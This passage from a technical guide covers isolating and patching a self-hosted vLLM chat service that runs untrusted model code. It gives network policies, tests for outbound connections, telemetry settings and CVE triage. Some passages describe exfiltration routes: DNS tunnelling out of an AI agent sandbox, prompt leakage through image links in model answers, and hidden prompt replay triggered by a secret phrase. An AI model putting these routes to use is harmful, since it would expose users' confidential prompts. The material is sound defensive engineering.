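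For the example service, baking is the best choice. A single digest is simple to check and explain to the security team, and separate layers already make small patches easy. A mounted image makes more sense when a company runs ten models on the same version of vLLM, because the company can patch the server without rebuilding ten images. A network volume is mainly useful when the nodes have too little disk space for the weights.

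Some publishers also supply their models as containers. Elastic's *On-prem in under 5 minutes* announced that all 28 Jina AI models were available as containers that make no outside connections. This could save an engineer several days with a model like `jina-embeddings-v3`, whose code is in a second repository. But the publisher then chooses every package in the image as well as the model's code, so the engineer has much more to review. The company also depends on the publisher for security fixes. The engineer would still pin the image by digest and run it on the isolated network.

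## Cutting off the network and testing that nothing leaves

The finished image can start without downloading anything, but programs inside it can still open connections if they have network access. Offline mode doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to calls that Hugging Face's library makes to the hub. Even Hugging Face's download tool has a separate setting, `HF_HUB_DISABLE_UPDATE_CHECK`, to turn off the warning it prints when PyPI has a newer version.

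A no-egress guarantee has to come from the network, which drops packets regardless of which program sent them. The block is much easier to enforce if it has no exceptions. A service that downloads its model at start-up needs an opening to the hub or an internal store, and malicious code can use the same opening. The baked image needs no opening, because the node fetches it before the container starts. Logging doesn't need one either, because log collectors can read the container's output from the node. Colleagues' requests come in from outside, and a firewall that tracks connections lets the service answer them without letting it start connections of its own.

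### No network interface

On a single server, the engineer can run the container with no network at all. With `--network none`, Docker's *None network driver* explains, a container has only a loopback device, which programs inside it use to talk to each other. Requests can still arrive through a Unix socket, a special file that two programs on the same machine use to exchange data:

```
docker run --rm --gpus all --network none --read-only \
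  --tmpfs /tmp:exec --tmpfs /scratch:exec -v /srv/chat:/socket \
  company/example-7b-chat:2026-12-05 --uds /socket/vllm.sock
```

A small gateway program on the server receives colleagues' requests and passes them to the socket. Kubernetes has no equivalent setting, so the cluster needs rules about what a pod may connect to. A pod is a group of one or more containers that share a network connection.

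### A default-deny rule in Kubernetes

Pods can connect to anything by default. This policy changes that for every pod in `chat`, the namespace (a named section of the cluster) that holds the service:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: chat-isolated
  namespace: chat
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
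        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

The policy covers egress but has no egress rules, so pods can't start any connections. The ingress rule lets only the gateway send requests to vLLM.

Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a network policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it. Kubernetes accepts the policy file either way, so even a correct policy can leave the network open. Policies are also additive, so if a colleague adds an allow-all policy while debugging, the pods can connect anywhere again, even though the original file hasn't changed. On EKS, the Kubernetes service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the security team can prevent this with a cluster-wide deny rule set at the admin level. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* explains that a policy in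 one namespace can't override such a rule.

Kubernetes and AWS document several other gaps:

| Gap | What to do |
|---|---|
| A pod can always reach the node it runs on | Keep unnecessary services off the node |
| The policy may not cover protocols other than TCP, UDP and SCTP, such as ping | Test ping separately |
| Most plugins ignore policies for pods that use the node's own network (`hostNetwork`) | Forbid `hostNetwork` in this namespace |
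| EKS doesn't apply policies to a pod's additional network interfaces | Don't attach any to this service |
| EKS doesn't apply policies to standalone pods | Run the service, and the tests, as a Deployment |

Additional interfaces deserve attention on GPU clusters, which sometimes use them for fast traffic between nodes.

The rule may also take effect after B's code has started running. By default, EKS sets up a new pod's policies while the pod is starting and allows all traffic until it has finished, according to AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies*. B's code would have no prompts to steal yet, but it could open a connection. Whether a new policy closes existing connections depends on the Kubernetes network plugin, so the code might still be able to use this one to send out later prompts. Setting `NETWORK_POLICY_ENFORCING_MODE` to `strict` makes pods start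 with all traffic blocked. This setting affects the whole cluster, including its DNS servers, so other teams need to write policies for their own pods before it is turned on.

### DNS

When a program looks up a domain name, DNS servers may pass the query on to a server run by the domain's owner. The owner can then read whatever the program put in the name, even if a firewall blocks all other traffic.

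BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a product with this weakness. AWS had advertised the sandbox, which runs code for AI agents, as completely isolated. When the researchers tried to contact their own server from inside it, the command appeared to fail, but the DNS query reached them. They then sent commands in and copied files out using only DNS. Each query held up to 45 bytes, encoded as 60 characters, so a 900-character prompt would take about 20 queries. AWS first decided to correct its documentation rather than fix the sandbox, then closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

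The default-deny policy blocks DNS as well, and Kubernetes suggests adding an exception for services that need it. The example service never starts a connection, so it has no names to look up. Two lines in the pod's specification make ordinary lookups fail immediately instead of waiting for a reply:

```yaml
dnsPolicy: None
dnsConfig: {nameservers: ["127.0.0.1"]}
```

B's code can still send a query to any other address, so the policy has to block those queries. Some clusters run a DNS cache on every node. A pod can always reach its own node, so the cache may still resolve the pod's queries, and the engineer needs to test whether it does.

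Many companies add a second barrier by giving the nodes no route to the internet. On AWS, the nodes can still send DNS queries through AWS's own resolver. AWS's *Network ACL basics* explains that a subnet's access rules can't block these queries, and AWS confirms that security groups, its firewalls for individual machines, can't either. AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic* describes a separate product that can filter them. The engineer could use it to allow only the names that the nodes themselves need.

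### The cloud metadata address

Cloud providers run a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where a machine can look up details about itself. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that pods can reach this service by default on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean, and that it may give them the node's credentials. Code that obtained these credentials might be able to change the cluster's network from inside. For example, AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking* notes that an EKS node has permission to attach network interfaces.

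The default-deny policy should cover this address. As a second barrier, AWS recommends requiring version 2 of the service and limiting its replies to one network hop:

```
aws ec2 modify-instance-metadata-options --instance-id "$NODE" \
  --http-tokens required --http-put-response-hop-limit 1
```

A container's network usually adds a hop, so the reply never reaches the container. Requiring version 2 without the hop limit isn't enough, according to Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) tested the hop limit on ECS, another AWS container service, and found that whether it worked depended on how the containers connected to the network. A pod with `hostNetwork` has no extra hop, so the limit won't stop it.

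### Internal services

A firewall at the edge of the company's network doesn't stop B's code from reaching internal databases, file stores and the image registry. The code could copy prompts to any internal system that accepts files, and another process might later send them outside. The Kubernetes policy blocks these internal connections too, so it is worth using even on a cluster with no internet route.

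By default, each pod also gets a Kubernetes access token, which the ARTEX malware looked for. The example service doesn't use the token, so the engineer adds `automountServiceAccountToken: false` to the pod's specification.

Ordinary features can also cause internal connections. OSV describes a flaw in vLLM's image handling, CVE-2025-6242, that let a user submit an internal address as an image link, which the server would try to fetch. vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` option restricts such links, but vLLM enforces it in its own code, so B's code could bypass it.

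Larger models sometimes need an exception to the network block because one copy runs across several nodes. vLLM's *Security* says that traffic between those nodes is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. The 7-billion-parameter model in the example fits on one ordinary data-center GPU, so it doesn't need this exception.

### Managed isolation on SageMaker

A company can also leave the network rules to a cloud provider. SageMaker, AWS's service for running models, gives containers internet access by default, but it has a setting that removes it:

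```python
sagemaker.create_model(
    ModelName="example-7b-chat", ExecutionRoleArn=role,
    PrimaryContainer={"Image": image}, EnableNetworkIsolation=True)
```

According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), a container in this mode can't call any outside service, including Amazon's S3 file store, and receives no AWS credentials. SageMaker moves any necessary files outside the container. AWS requires this mode for models from its Marketplace. AWS's *Service restrictions and quotas* tells sellers not to rely on outgoing calls because they will fail.

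AWS also lets customers write their own rules for a private network, but warns that they may make mistakes. A single setting is easier to get right and to audit. The engineer should still test it, since AWS also promised complete isolation for the sandbox in BeyondTrust's report.

### Why allowing only the model hub is not enough

Blocking everything except Hugging Face would not have stopped the ARTEX malware, which uploaded stolen credentials there with the attacker's own token.

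ThreatRoundup recommends a proxy that allows downloads but blocks uploads to addresses of the form `/api/models/*/commit/`. This would probably have stopped ARTEX, but would presumably have missed the malware that Satou analysed, which uploaded files to private datasets instead of model repositories. The hub also accepts uploads through Git, at other addresses. The proxy has to decrypt all HTTPS traffic to the hub to apply any such rule. An internal mirror that the servers can only read from is simpler, and the baked image doesn't need a mirror at all.

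### A test plan

People often test isolation by running a command inside a container and checking that it fails. Collabnix's *Deny egress traffic that has no rules* does this with `wget google.com`, which produces the error `bad address`. That error shows only that the name lookup failed, and a connection to a numeric address might still have worked. In BeyondTrust's test, data had already left when the command failed. The engineer therefore needs a server outside the company that records what arrives, and a domain whose DNS queries go to that server.

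This script makes the attempts. The first address belongs to the engineer's outside server and the last to an internal database:

```python
import socket

targets = [("203.0.113.10", 443), ("169.254.169.254", 80),
           ("fd00:ec2::254", 80), ("10.20.0.15", 5432)]
for host, port in targets:
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=5).close()
        print(host, "CONNECTED")
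    except OSError as error:
        print(host, error)
try:
    print("DNS ANSWERED", socket.gethostbyname("run17.test.example.com"))
except OSError as error:
    print("DNS", error)
```

The third address is the metadata service's IPv6 address on AWS. The engineer runs the script inside the real service:

```
kubectl exec -i -n chat deploy/chat -- python3 - < attempts.py
```

Each connection attempt should end in a timeout or "Network is unreachable". "Connection refused" needs investigation, because it often means that the packet reached the other machine, which rejected it. The engineer then runs the script from a pod with an open network. If the outside server doesn't record that run, the lack of records from the real test isn't evidence that the traffic was blocked. The DNS test should look up a different name each time, because a cached answer could keep the query from reaching the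 outside server.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start the image on a new machine with empty caches and `--network none` | The service starts and answers prompts |
| Run the script in the live service | Every attempt fails, and the outside server records nothing |
| Run the script repeatedly from the moment a new pod starts | The same, including in the first second |
| Ping the outside server from the live service | No reply, and the outside server records nothing |
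| Capture packets during loading, the first prompts and the next half hour | Only replies to the engineer's own requests |
| Look for vLLM's usage file | The file doesn't exist |

The start-up test shows that the service doesn't need a network, but not whether something tried to use one. With `--network none`, there is no interface on which to capture an attempt. The packet capture therefore needs a network that carries packets out of the container and then drops them. On a test machine, the engineer can set this up with Docker's ordinary network:

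```
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i docker0 -j DROP
sudo tcpdump -ni docker0 -w load.pcap
```

In another terminal, the engineer starts the image with `--dns 192.0.2.53`, an address where no server exists, so that any lookup shows up in the capture. Afterwards, this command lists everything the container sent except its answers:

```
tcpdump -nr load.pcap 'ip and src host 172.17.0.2 and not src port 8000'
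```

It should print nothing. If it prints something, B's code may not be the cause. *I Found Suspicious DNS Calls on AWS* describes repeated lookups for an internal Google Cloud address in the DNS logs of an AWS service. They came from a monitoring library checking which cloud it was running on, though they looked like an intruder exploring the network. To find the source of the traffic, the engineer can remove packages one at a time or search their source code for the hostname.

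### Usage reporting by inference servers

The inference server is the most likely source of unexpected traffic. vLLM sends usage data by default, according to its *Usage Stats Collection*. The data includes the GPU type, cloud provider, server settings and model architecture name, but no prompts. This is fairly harmless, but it breaks a promise that nothing leaves the machine, and for an unusual model the architecture name could reveal what the company is running.

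The vLLM source shows that the server sends a report when it starts and a shorter one every 10 minutes. If it can't connect, it ignores the error and records it only in debug logs, so reporting could stay on for years on an isolated cluster without anyone noticing, until somebody ran the same image on a connected machine. But vLLM writes each report to a local file before trying to send it, so if that file exists, reporting is on. With the example's home folder, the file is `/scratch/.config/vllm/usage_stats.json`.

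The build file turns off vLLM's usage reporting with `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1`. Starting the image once with that variable set to `0` tests the packet capture, because a working capture should then show a lookup for vLLM's statistics server.

Other servers do the same. Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference sends a signal every 15 minutes, but only when it runs in a Docker container, according to the company's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, so a test outside Docker would miss it. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM turns its reporting off when it detects an automated test system. A company that tested the image only in its build system would see no traffic, and reporting would start in production. `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` turns off reporting in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Python libraries, so it is worth adding to the image as well.

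### What an auditor should ask for

An environment variable such as `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` is not evidence of isolation. An auditor should ask for:

- every network policy in the namespace, exported from the running cluster, since a policy missing from the company's Git repository could allow traffic;
- the name, version and settings of the network plugin, including strict mode on EKS;
- the script's output from the live service, with the date and image digest, the outside server's log for the same period, and the successful run from the open pod;
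- the packet capture, with a note of how long it ran and which prompts the engineer sent;
- DNS query logs that show no lookups from the service;
- a list of everyone who can change the network rules, and a history of their changes;
- a list of exceptions, with a reason for each.

Kubernetes can't log blocked connections, but some plugins can. On EKS, each log entry records the source, the destination and whether the policy allowed or denied the connection. A denied connection from the example service is worth an alert, because the service has no reason to attempt one. For SageMaker, the auditor can ask for the result of the automatic check SageMaker.5. The check fails if a hosted model has the isolation setting turned off, according to Cloudaware's *[SageMaker.5] SageMaker models should have network isolation enabled*.

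These records cover only the moment when the script ran, so the engineer should rerun it after every change to the cluster's network, and could also schedule it to run daily.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Malicious code in an isolated container can still change the model's answers. It could give colleagues wrong information, or suggest a command that installs malware on their laptops, which do have internet access.

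Answers can also carry data out. If the chat page displays images from the web, the model's code could add an image link with part of the prompt in its address. The user's browser would then send that text to the attacker when it fetched the image, and the cluster's network rules would not stop it. The chat page should therefore never load outside images or link previews. The code could also store prompts in memory and repeat them to anyone who sends a secret phrase. This would require access to the service, which an attacker could get through a dishonest colleague or a stolen account. Teams that must not see each other's material need separate copies of the service, each in its own container.

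Prompts can also leak through logs. B's code can print them to the container's output, and many more people may be able to read the company's logs than the prompts themselves. The engineer should send a distinctive test prompt and search the logs for it. This will catch code that carelessly logs prompts as plain text, but not code that encodes them first.

The code can still attack whatever it can reach, especially the node. The network policy applies only to the pod, so code that escapes its container, as one of the fake Qwen2 models could, gets the node's network access. Attackers have moved through systems in this way. Axios reports that in July's break-in at Hugging Face, the agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it and then gained further privileges. Escaped code can reach less if the node runs only this service and has its own firewall that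 allows access to little more than the registry and the cluster's control system.

Isolation also doesn't keep the service running. B's code could crash the service, slow it down or make it stop answering on a chosen date. Kubernetes can restart a crashed container, but the container would run the same code again. Keeping a tested alternative model in the registry, such as the runner-up from the original comparison, would let colleagues keep working while the engineer investigates.

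## Patching and updating an image you own

Pinning every part of the image blocks security fixes as well as unreviewed changes. The flaws in the example image remain until the engineer builds a new image, and more of them become public every month.

### What the owner takes over

The image combines parts from eight suppliers, and no single one of them reports flaws in all the others' work:

| Part | Where to learn about flaws | How a fix gets into the image |
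|---|---|---|
| Operating-system packages | The Linux distribution's security notices | New base image |
| GPU libraries | NVIDIA's security bulletins | New base image, sometimes with a new driver on the nodes |
| Python | Python's security announcements | New base image |
| PyTorch | GitHub advisories and release notes | Usually with a new vLLM version |
| Transformers | GitHub advisories and release notes | A version that vLLM supports |
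| vLLM | GitHub advisories and release notes | New base image |
| B's code | B's commit history | Review of the changes, then a new vendored copy |
| A's weights and chat template | A's page and commit history | New download and review |

Vulnerability scanners are little help with the last two rows. They compare the names and versions of published packages with lists of known flaws, and a folder of vendored Python files has neither. If B's publisher fixes a bug, there will probably be no CVE either. The engineer can keep a clone of B on a connected machine and list what has changed since the approved commit:

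```
git -C b-upstream fetch
git -C b-upstream log --oneline \
  e28b4f719d3c06a5f1b7e84c2d905a63bf17c8d0..origin/main -- '*.py'
```

Most changes, such as new training features, need no action, but a fix for wrong answers or careless file handling is worth reviewing and copying. The engineer should also check that both repositories are still available, because a disabled repository may be the only sign that somebody has found malware in it.

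### How often vLLM and Transformers change

Both projects released new feature versions more than twice as often in 2026 as in 2025, even though the 2026 figures don't cover the whole year:

| | vLLM | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature versions, 2025 | 7 (0.7 to 0.13) | 10 (4.48 to 4.57) |
| Feature versions, 2026 | 20 (0.14 to 0.33) | 23 (5.0 to 5.22) |
| Known flaws, 2025 | 18 | 19 |
| Known flaws, 2026 | 37 | 5 |

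vLLM (2026) released version 0.21.0 on 15 May, and vLLM had reached 0.33.0 by early December, so a new feature version came out at least every 17 days on average. Patch releases come on top of that. By June 2026, releasealert.dev had counted 167 vLLM releases of all kinds, or one about every seven days over the life of the project.

The counts of flaws are less exact. The vLLM figures come from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, which leaves out at least two of the 2026 flaws that let custom code run without permission and has two entries for what looks like the same video flaw. The true number for 2026 is probably about 40. More than half of the entries describe ways to crash the server or exhaust its memory. More people may be looking for flaws in vLLM, so the increase since 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that it has become less safe.

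Corgea advertises 56 vulnerabilities for Transformers, but it lists many of them twice. The list has only 32 different CVE numbers, 19 from 2025 and five from 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Transformers package* has only 12 from 2025 and three from 2026. Part of the difference comes from eight flaws with 2025 numbers that appeared together in Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260116118* (2026) on 16 January 2026. The year in a CVE number is often the year someone reserved the number rather than the year the flaw became public.

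Databases also differ in how quickly they add a flaw. GCVE's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2025) dates the public record of CVE-2025-62426 to 21 November 2025. The Python community's advisory database published its entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026), on 7 July 2026. A scanner that relied on that database alone would have missed the flaw for those 228 days, so the engineer should use a scanner that combines several databases.

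### How one fix reached its users

CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that let a model's configuration file download and run an attention kernel, shows how long a finished fix can take to reach people. Most of these dates come from Pluto Security:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Transformers 4.56.0 introduces the flaw |
| 23 February 2026 | Pluto reports it through huntr, a site that handles bug reports |
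| 2 March | A Hugging Face developer publicly proposes a change called "Fix kernels security issue" |
| 3 March | Hugging Face accepts the change |
| 4 March | Hugging Face releases the fix in 5.3.0 |
| 5 April | Weekly downloads of fixed versions overtake those of vulnerable ones |
| 24 May | The CVE record becomes public |
| 4 June | The technology press reports the flaw |

Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the report, even though huntr's automated system had wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. But a company that followed only CVE records could not have known until 24 May that it needed to upgrade. An attacker who watched the project's proposed changes could have worked out the flaw as early as 2 March, two days before anyone could install the fix.

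Old versions were still widely installed after the flaw became public. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) reports that vulnerable versions still made up about a fourth of weekly installations, a figure it took from Pluto. Pluto used public PyPI download data and put the share at about 23%, or 7 to 8 million installations a week, nearly three months after the fix. These numbers are consistent, since 146 million downloads a month is about 34 million a week, and 23% of that is 7.8 million.

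The 23% is a share of downloads, though, and doesn't measure how many machines are at risk. An automated test system may download the same version hundreds of times a day, while an image built in February adds nothing to the count even if it still runs on 50 nodes. The figure also leaves out versions older than 4.56.0, which don't have this flaw but have others.

The flaw also required the optional `kernels` package. In the 27 weeks before the fix, `kernels` had about 1.7 million downloads, less than 1% of the 232 million for the vulnerable versions of Transformers. The share of installations that an attacker could have exploited was therefore probably far below a quarter. Pluto argues, perhaps correctly, that the machines with `kernels` were the most valuable targets, because they tend to be GPU servers that hold company credentials.

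A company that upgraded Transformers every month, without waiting for an advisory, would have had the fix by early April, about seven weeks before the CVE record appeared. Upgrading was harder for vLLM users because no 4.x version of Transformers had the fix, and vLLM didn't announce support for Transformers 5 until version 0.20.0, later that spring. Until then, the simplest protection was to remove `kernels` from the image.

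Upgrading doesn't reveal whether an attacker got in earlier. Pluto recommends searching stored configuration files for the malicious entry, which the engineer can do on the laptop and the internal mirror:

```
grep -Rl _attn_implementation_internal --include=config.json \
  ~/.cache/huggingface /srv/mirror
```

Hugging Face still publishes some security changes with little explanation. According to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026), Transformers 5.22.2 came out on 6 November with one line about hardening the Jinja sandbox and no severity rating. Ten days earlier, the company had labelled Diffusers 0.42.1 a security release. That version fixed another way to bypass `trust_remote_code`, so 0.38.0 is no longer a safe minimum for Diffusers.

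### Which flaws matter on an isolated cluster

A scanner may report dozens of flaws in the image, most of which can't harm the service. To find those that can, the engineer needs to know where malicious input would come from and whether it could reach the vulnerable code.

Flaws that require a download from the hub, such as CVE-2026-4372 and CVE-2026-80047, are usually unreachable on the example cluster. CVE-2026-80047 saved refused code to disk, and in its reply in CERT/CC's note, Hugging Face recommends offline mode for people who can't upgrade yet. Corgea lists both flaws at a severity of 7.8 out of 10 because a general score doesn't account for a particular company's network.

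Flaws in features that the service doesn't use are also a low priority. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers' `Trainer` class, but a server that only answers prompts never calls that class. Several flaws in the January bulletin involve converting a malicious model file. Both kinds matter more on the laptop where the engineer converts or trains models.

Blocking outbound traffic doesn't protect against malicious requests, because the service still has to accept incoming requests. For example, a user can ask vLLM for an answer that matches a regular expression, a pattern that describes text such as a date or a postcode. vLLM first compiles the pattern into rules for generating the answer. Before version 0.24.0, it put no time limit on this step, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. A pattern with nested repetition, such as `(a+)+b`, could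 make the number of cases grow exponentially, so a single request could hang the server.

The example image contains vLLM 0.22.0, so any colleague, or anyone who had stolen a colleague's password, could stop the service this way. The attack needs no connection to the hub and works on a text-only model.

Another flaw on GitLab's list could be worse for a confidential service. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. Because of an error in one of vLLM's GPU kernels, the last user in a batch could, under certain conditions, receive part or all of the first user's answer. This could presumably happen without an attacker.

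Whether a flaw in image or video handling affects a server depends on the type of model it runs. In one case, adding 74 bytes to a request raised the server's peak memory use from 2,271 to 13,629 mebibytes, but only on servers running Qwen2-VL or Qwen3-VL, which accept video. The example model accepts only text, so this flaw doesn't affect servers running it.

An engineer running a video model on vLLM would have had to act quickly on CVE-2026-22778. An error message revealed where vLLM kept data in memory, which cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from about 4 billion to eight. A malformed video could then use a bug in the decoder to run commands on the server. NixOS lists versions from 0.8.3 as affected, until the fix in 0.14.1. Isolating the server may not have been enough to prevent the attack. The published attack sends a link to the video, which an isolated server couldn't open,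 but vLLM also accepts video data inside the request.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Example service |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372, attention kernels | A download from the hub | Unreachable |
| CVE-2026-1839, `Trainer` class | Someone to resume training from a malicious file | Unreachable |
| Memory exhaustion through video options | A server running Qwen2-VL or Qwen3-VL | Unreachable |
| vLLM API-key bypass, rated 9.1 | A direct connection to vLLM | Fixed in 0.22.0 |
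| Regular expression that hangs the server | Permission to send a prompt | Reachable |
| One user's answer sent to another | Possibly nothing | Reachable until the engineer confirms a fix |

NixOS lists the API-key bypass in all vLLM versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. Even on an affected version, the network policy would have limited the damage, because it allows only the gateway to connect to vLLM.

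A reasonable rule is to patch a reachable flaw within three days if an attacker could use it to run code or expose prompts, and within a week or two if they could only use it to stop the service. Unreachable flaws can wait for the next scheduled update, but they still need fixing because a later change to the model or the network could make them reachable. The engineer should record the reason for each decision so that nobody has to work it out again when the scanner next reports the same flaw.

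The gateway can block many of these attacks before a patch is ready. Many of the flaws on GitLab's list depend on optional request fields, including regular expressions, video settings and the number of answers to generate. If the gateway forwards only the messages, the maximum answer length and one or two other settings, an attacker can't use the other fields. This doesn't stop attacks on flaws that ordinary prompts can trigger.

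Blocking unused fields also helps when a fix is incomplete, as often happens with vLLM. At least six of GitLab's 37 entries for 2026 describe an attack route that an earlier fix or proposed fix had missed. For example, the regular-expression fix left a third pattern-matching component without a time limit. CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in how vLLM reads prompts that users send as arrays of numbers, needed more than one repair. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the first fix only turned the feature off by default. According to a later advisory, two such prompts in one request could bypass the protection that followed.

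### When an upgrade breaks the model's code

B's publisher wrote its code for a particular version of Transformers, and a later version may not run it. Developers often complained about version conflicts in the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read. They described models that failed because the installed library was too old or too new, and features that disappeared with little notice or no migration guide. Some who worked in production or in regulated industries doubted that such models would keep working over several product cycles. People rarely post about upgrades that go well, so these discussions don't show how often an upgrade breaks a model.

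Transformers 5 was a particularly large change, released on 26 January 2026 according to overctrl's *release notes* (2026). NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describes it as the first major release in five years, with 1,200 commits since the previous version. It removed many outdated features and changed how the library loads weights and tokenizers, both of which custom code may rely on. vLLM 0.21.0 formally deprecated Transformers 4 109 days after that release, according to NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.21.0*. Deprecated features often still work for a while, but anyone with custom code for the old version had to plan to adapt it.

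An engineer often can't update one component without updating others. NewReleases' *vLLM v0.20.0* lists the move to Transformers 5 in the same release as PyTorch 2.11 and CUDA 13.0 (NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs). CUDA 13 also requires a newer GPU driver on every node. If the model fails after the upgrade, any of these four changes could be the cause.

Small updates can break custom code too. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Transformers 5.21.0 stopped vLLM from loading some custom models on 26 October 2026. The problem affected configuration classes that set `rope_scaling` (which controls how the model tracks word order in long texts) while Python was creating the configuration. Hugging Face released 5.21.1 three days later with the note "We broke remote code loading in vllm, this fixes it sorry everyone!" A team that tested the upgrade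 only on a model with a built-in class could easily have missed the problem.

The newest version of Transformers isn't always the best one for vLLM. In the notes for the 5.12.1 patch release (NewReleases, *pypi transformers 5.12.1*), Hugging Face said that vLLM would first target 5.10.3. The engineer should normally keep the version that comes with the vLLM image and change it separately only for an urgent fix. Upgrading vLLM can also remove support for a model. Version 0.29.0 dropped ten deprecated architectures, according to NewReleases.

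If B's code breaks, the engineer should first check whether the new version has a built-in class for the architecture. If it doesn't, B's publisher may already have fixed the problem, or the engineer can correct the vendored copy. An AI model can often draft the correction, but a person has to review each changed line and repeat the first load. If none of this works in time, the engineer can stay on the old version and block the vulnerable feature at the gateway.

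Staying on an old version for long makes the next upgrade harder. An engineer who waits a year may have to jump 20 vLLM versions. If the model then fails, the engineer can find the version that broke it in at most five tests, by testing the version halfway between the working and broken ones and repeating this on whichever half contains the failure. But fixing one problem may only reveal the next.

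### The update cycle

A scheduled monthly update is a sensible compromise. It skips some vLLM versions but picks up unannounced fixes and keeps each change small enough to investigate.

The cycle starts with an SBOM for the image that is already running. Syft, an open-source tool, can make one, and its companion Grype compares it with lists of known flaws:

```
syft company/example-7b-chat@sha256:90ad17…c35e \
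  -o cyclonedx-json=sbom.json
grype sbom:sbom.json
```

The SBOM is a small text file, so a connected machine can check it every day without downloading the 24-gigabyte image or contacting the cluster. When the next flaw appears, the engineer can search all the company's SBOMs to see which images contain the affected package. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) recommends keeping an inventory of models as well as libraries. For the example image, that means adding the commit hashes of A and B by hand, because Syft won't recognise them as packages. Syft may also miss libraries compiled into a Python package, such as the video decoder in CVE-2026-22778.

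To rebuild the image, the engineer changes the base image digest, creates a new lock file and runs the build. The weights layer should keep its old hash. The engineer also needs to repeat the network tests, because a new version may add its own downloads. For example, vLLM's instructions for 0.33.0 include `vllm download-kernels`, a command that fetches prebuilt GPU kernels to speed up startup. If the engineer wants these kernels, the build should fetch them so that their hashes can go into the manifest.

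The vLLM project uploaded version 0.33.0 to PyPI without a provenance record, so the engineer can't verify which source code the file came from. The engineer could build vLLM from source instead, but for most teams the extra work would outweigh the benefit.

The engineer then runs the 50 prompts from the acceptance record through the new image and compares its logits with those from the old image. After a change of PyTorch or CUDA, the two sets won't match exactly, because new GPU programs round numbers differently. To find out how much variation is normal, the engineer can run the old image several times with different batch sizes. A difference several times larger than that variation needs an explanation, even if the answers look fine. A short test of speed and memory use is also worthwhile, because an upgrade can make a correct model too slow.

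If the tests pass, the gateway can send 5% of requests to the new image for a day, then half, then all of them, while the engineer watches for errors, slow answers and blocked connections. This rollout requires enough spare GPUs to run both versions at once. If the update requires a new driver, the driver should be installed on the nodes first, because NVIDIA's newer drivers generally still run software built for older CUDA versions. The engineer can then go back to the old image without changing the driver.

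The example service keeps no data between requests, so going back is simple:

```
kubectl rollout undo -n chat deploy/chat
```

The previous image should stay on the nodes until the new one has run for a week or two, so that rolling back doesn't require another download. A rollback restores every flaw that the update fixed, so the engineer should set a deadline for trying the update again and keep the gateway's restrictions in place until then.

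Once the new image has proved reliable, the engineer needs to retire the old one, because a colleague could otherwise start it months later from an old configuration file. This means removing its digest from the cluster's list of permitted images and deleting the image from the nodes. Keeping one archived copy, with its SBOM and logs, may help if somebody later discovers that B's code was malicious.

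The model itself will eventually need retiring too. If B's publisher has stopped maintaining the code and repairing it takes longer with each upgrade, it makes sense to repeat the comparison with other models. After a year, a newer model with a built-in class may well give better answers.

### Hours per month

No published measurement covers a service quite like this one, so the following estimate relies on assumptions. It assumes one image and one model, with automatic builds, scans and tests already in place. Setting those up could take a week or two. The rate of four advisories a month is based on the roughly 45 for vLLM and Transformers in the first 11 months of 2026, and the other figures are guesses.

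| Task | Assumption | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM and Transformers advisories | 4 at 20 minutes each | 1.3 |
| Other scanner findings | 30 at 4 minutes each | 2.0 |
| Release notes, lock file and rebuild | One scheduled update | 2.0 |
| Output comparison and network tests | One scheduled update | 1.5 |
| Staged release | One scheduled update | 1.5 |
| Urgent patches | 5 hours every two months | 2.5 |
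| Repairs to B's code | 8 hours every four months | 2.0 |
| Total | | 12.8 |

The monthly workload varies widely around the average, from about 8 hours in a quiet month to about 21 in a month with both an urgent patch and a repair. The company needs a second person who can do the work, since a serious flaw may appear while the engineer is on holiday.

Repairing B's code accounts for only 2 of the 12.8 hours, which is roughly what a model with a built-in class would save. Most of the work comes from running an inference server at all. The repair figure is the least certain. If each repair took three full days instead of one, the total would rise to about 17 hours.

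If you added a second model on the same version of vLLM, the work on advisories and the rebuild would cover both models. The second model's own tests, release and repairs would add about 5 hours. Upgrading to every new vLLM version, almost two a month, would add about as much time without making the service much safer.

### Images that a vendor maintains

The company could also leave part of this work to a supplier. The vLLM project already does some of it by combining compatible versions of CUDA, PyTorch and Transformers in its official image. But fixes generally arrive in a new version, along with all the other changes.

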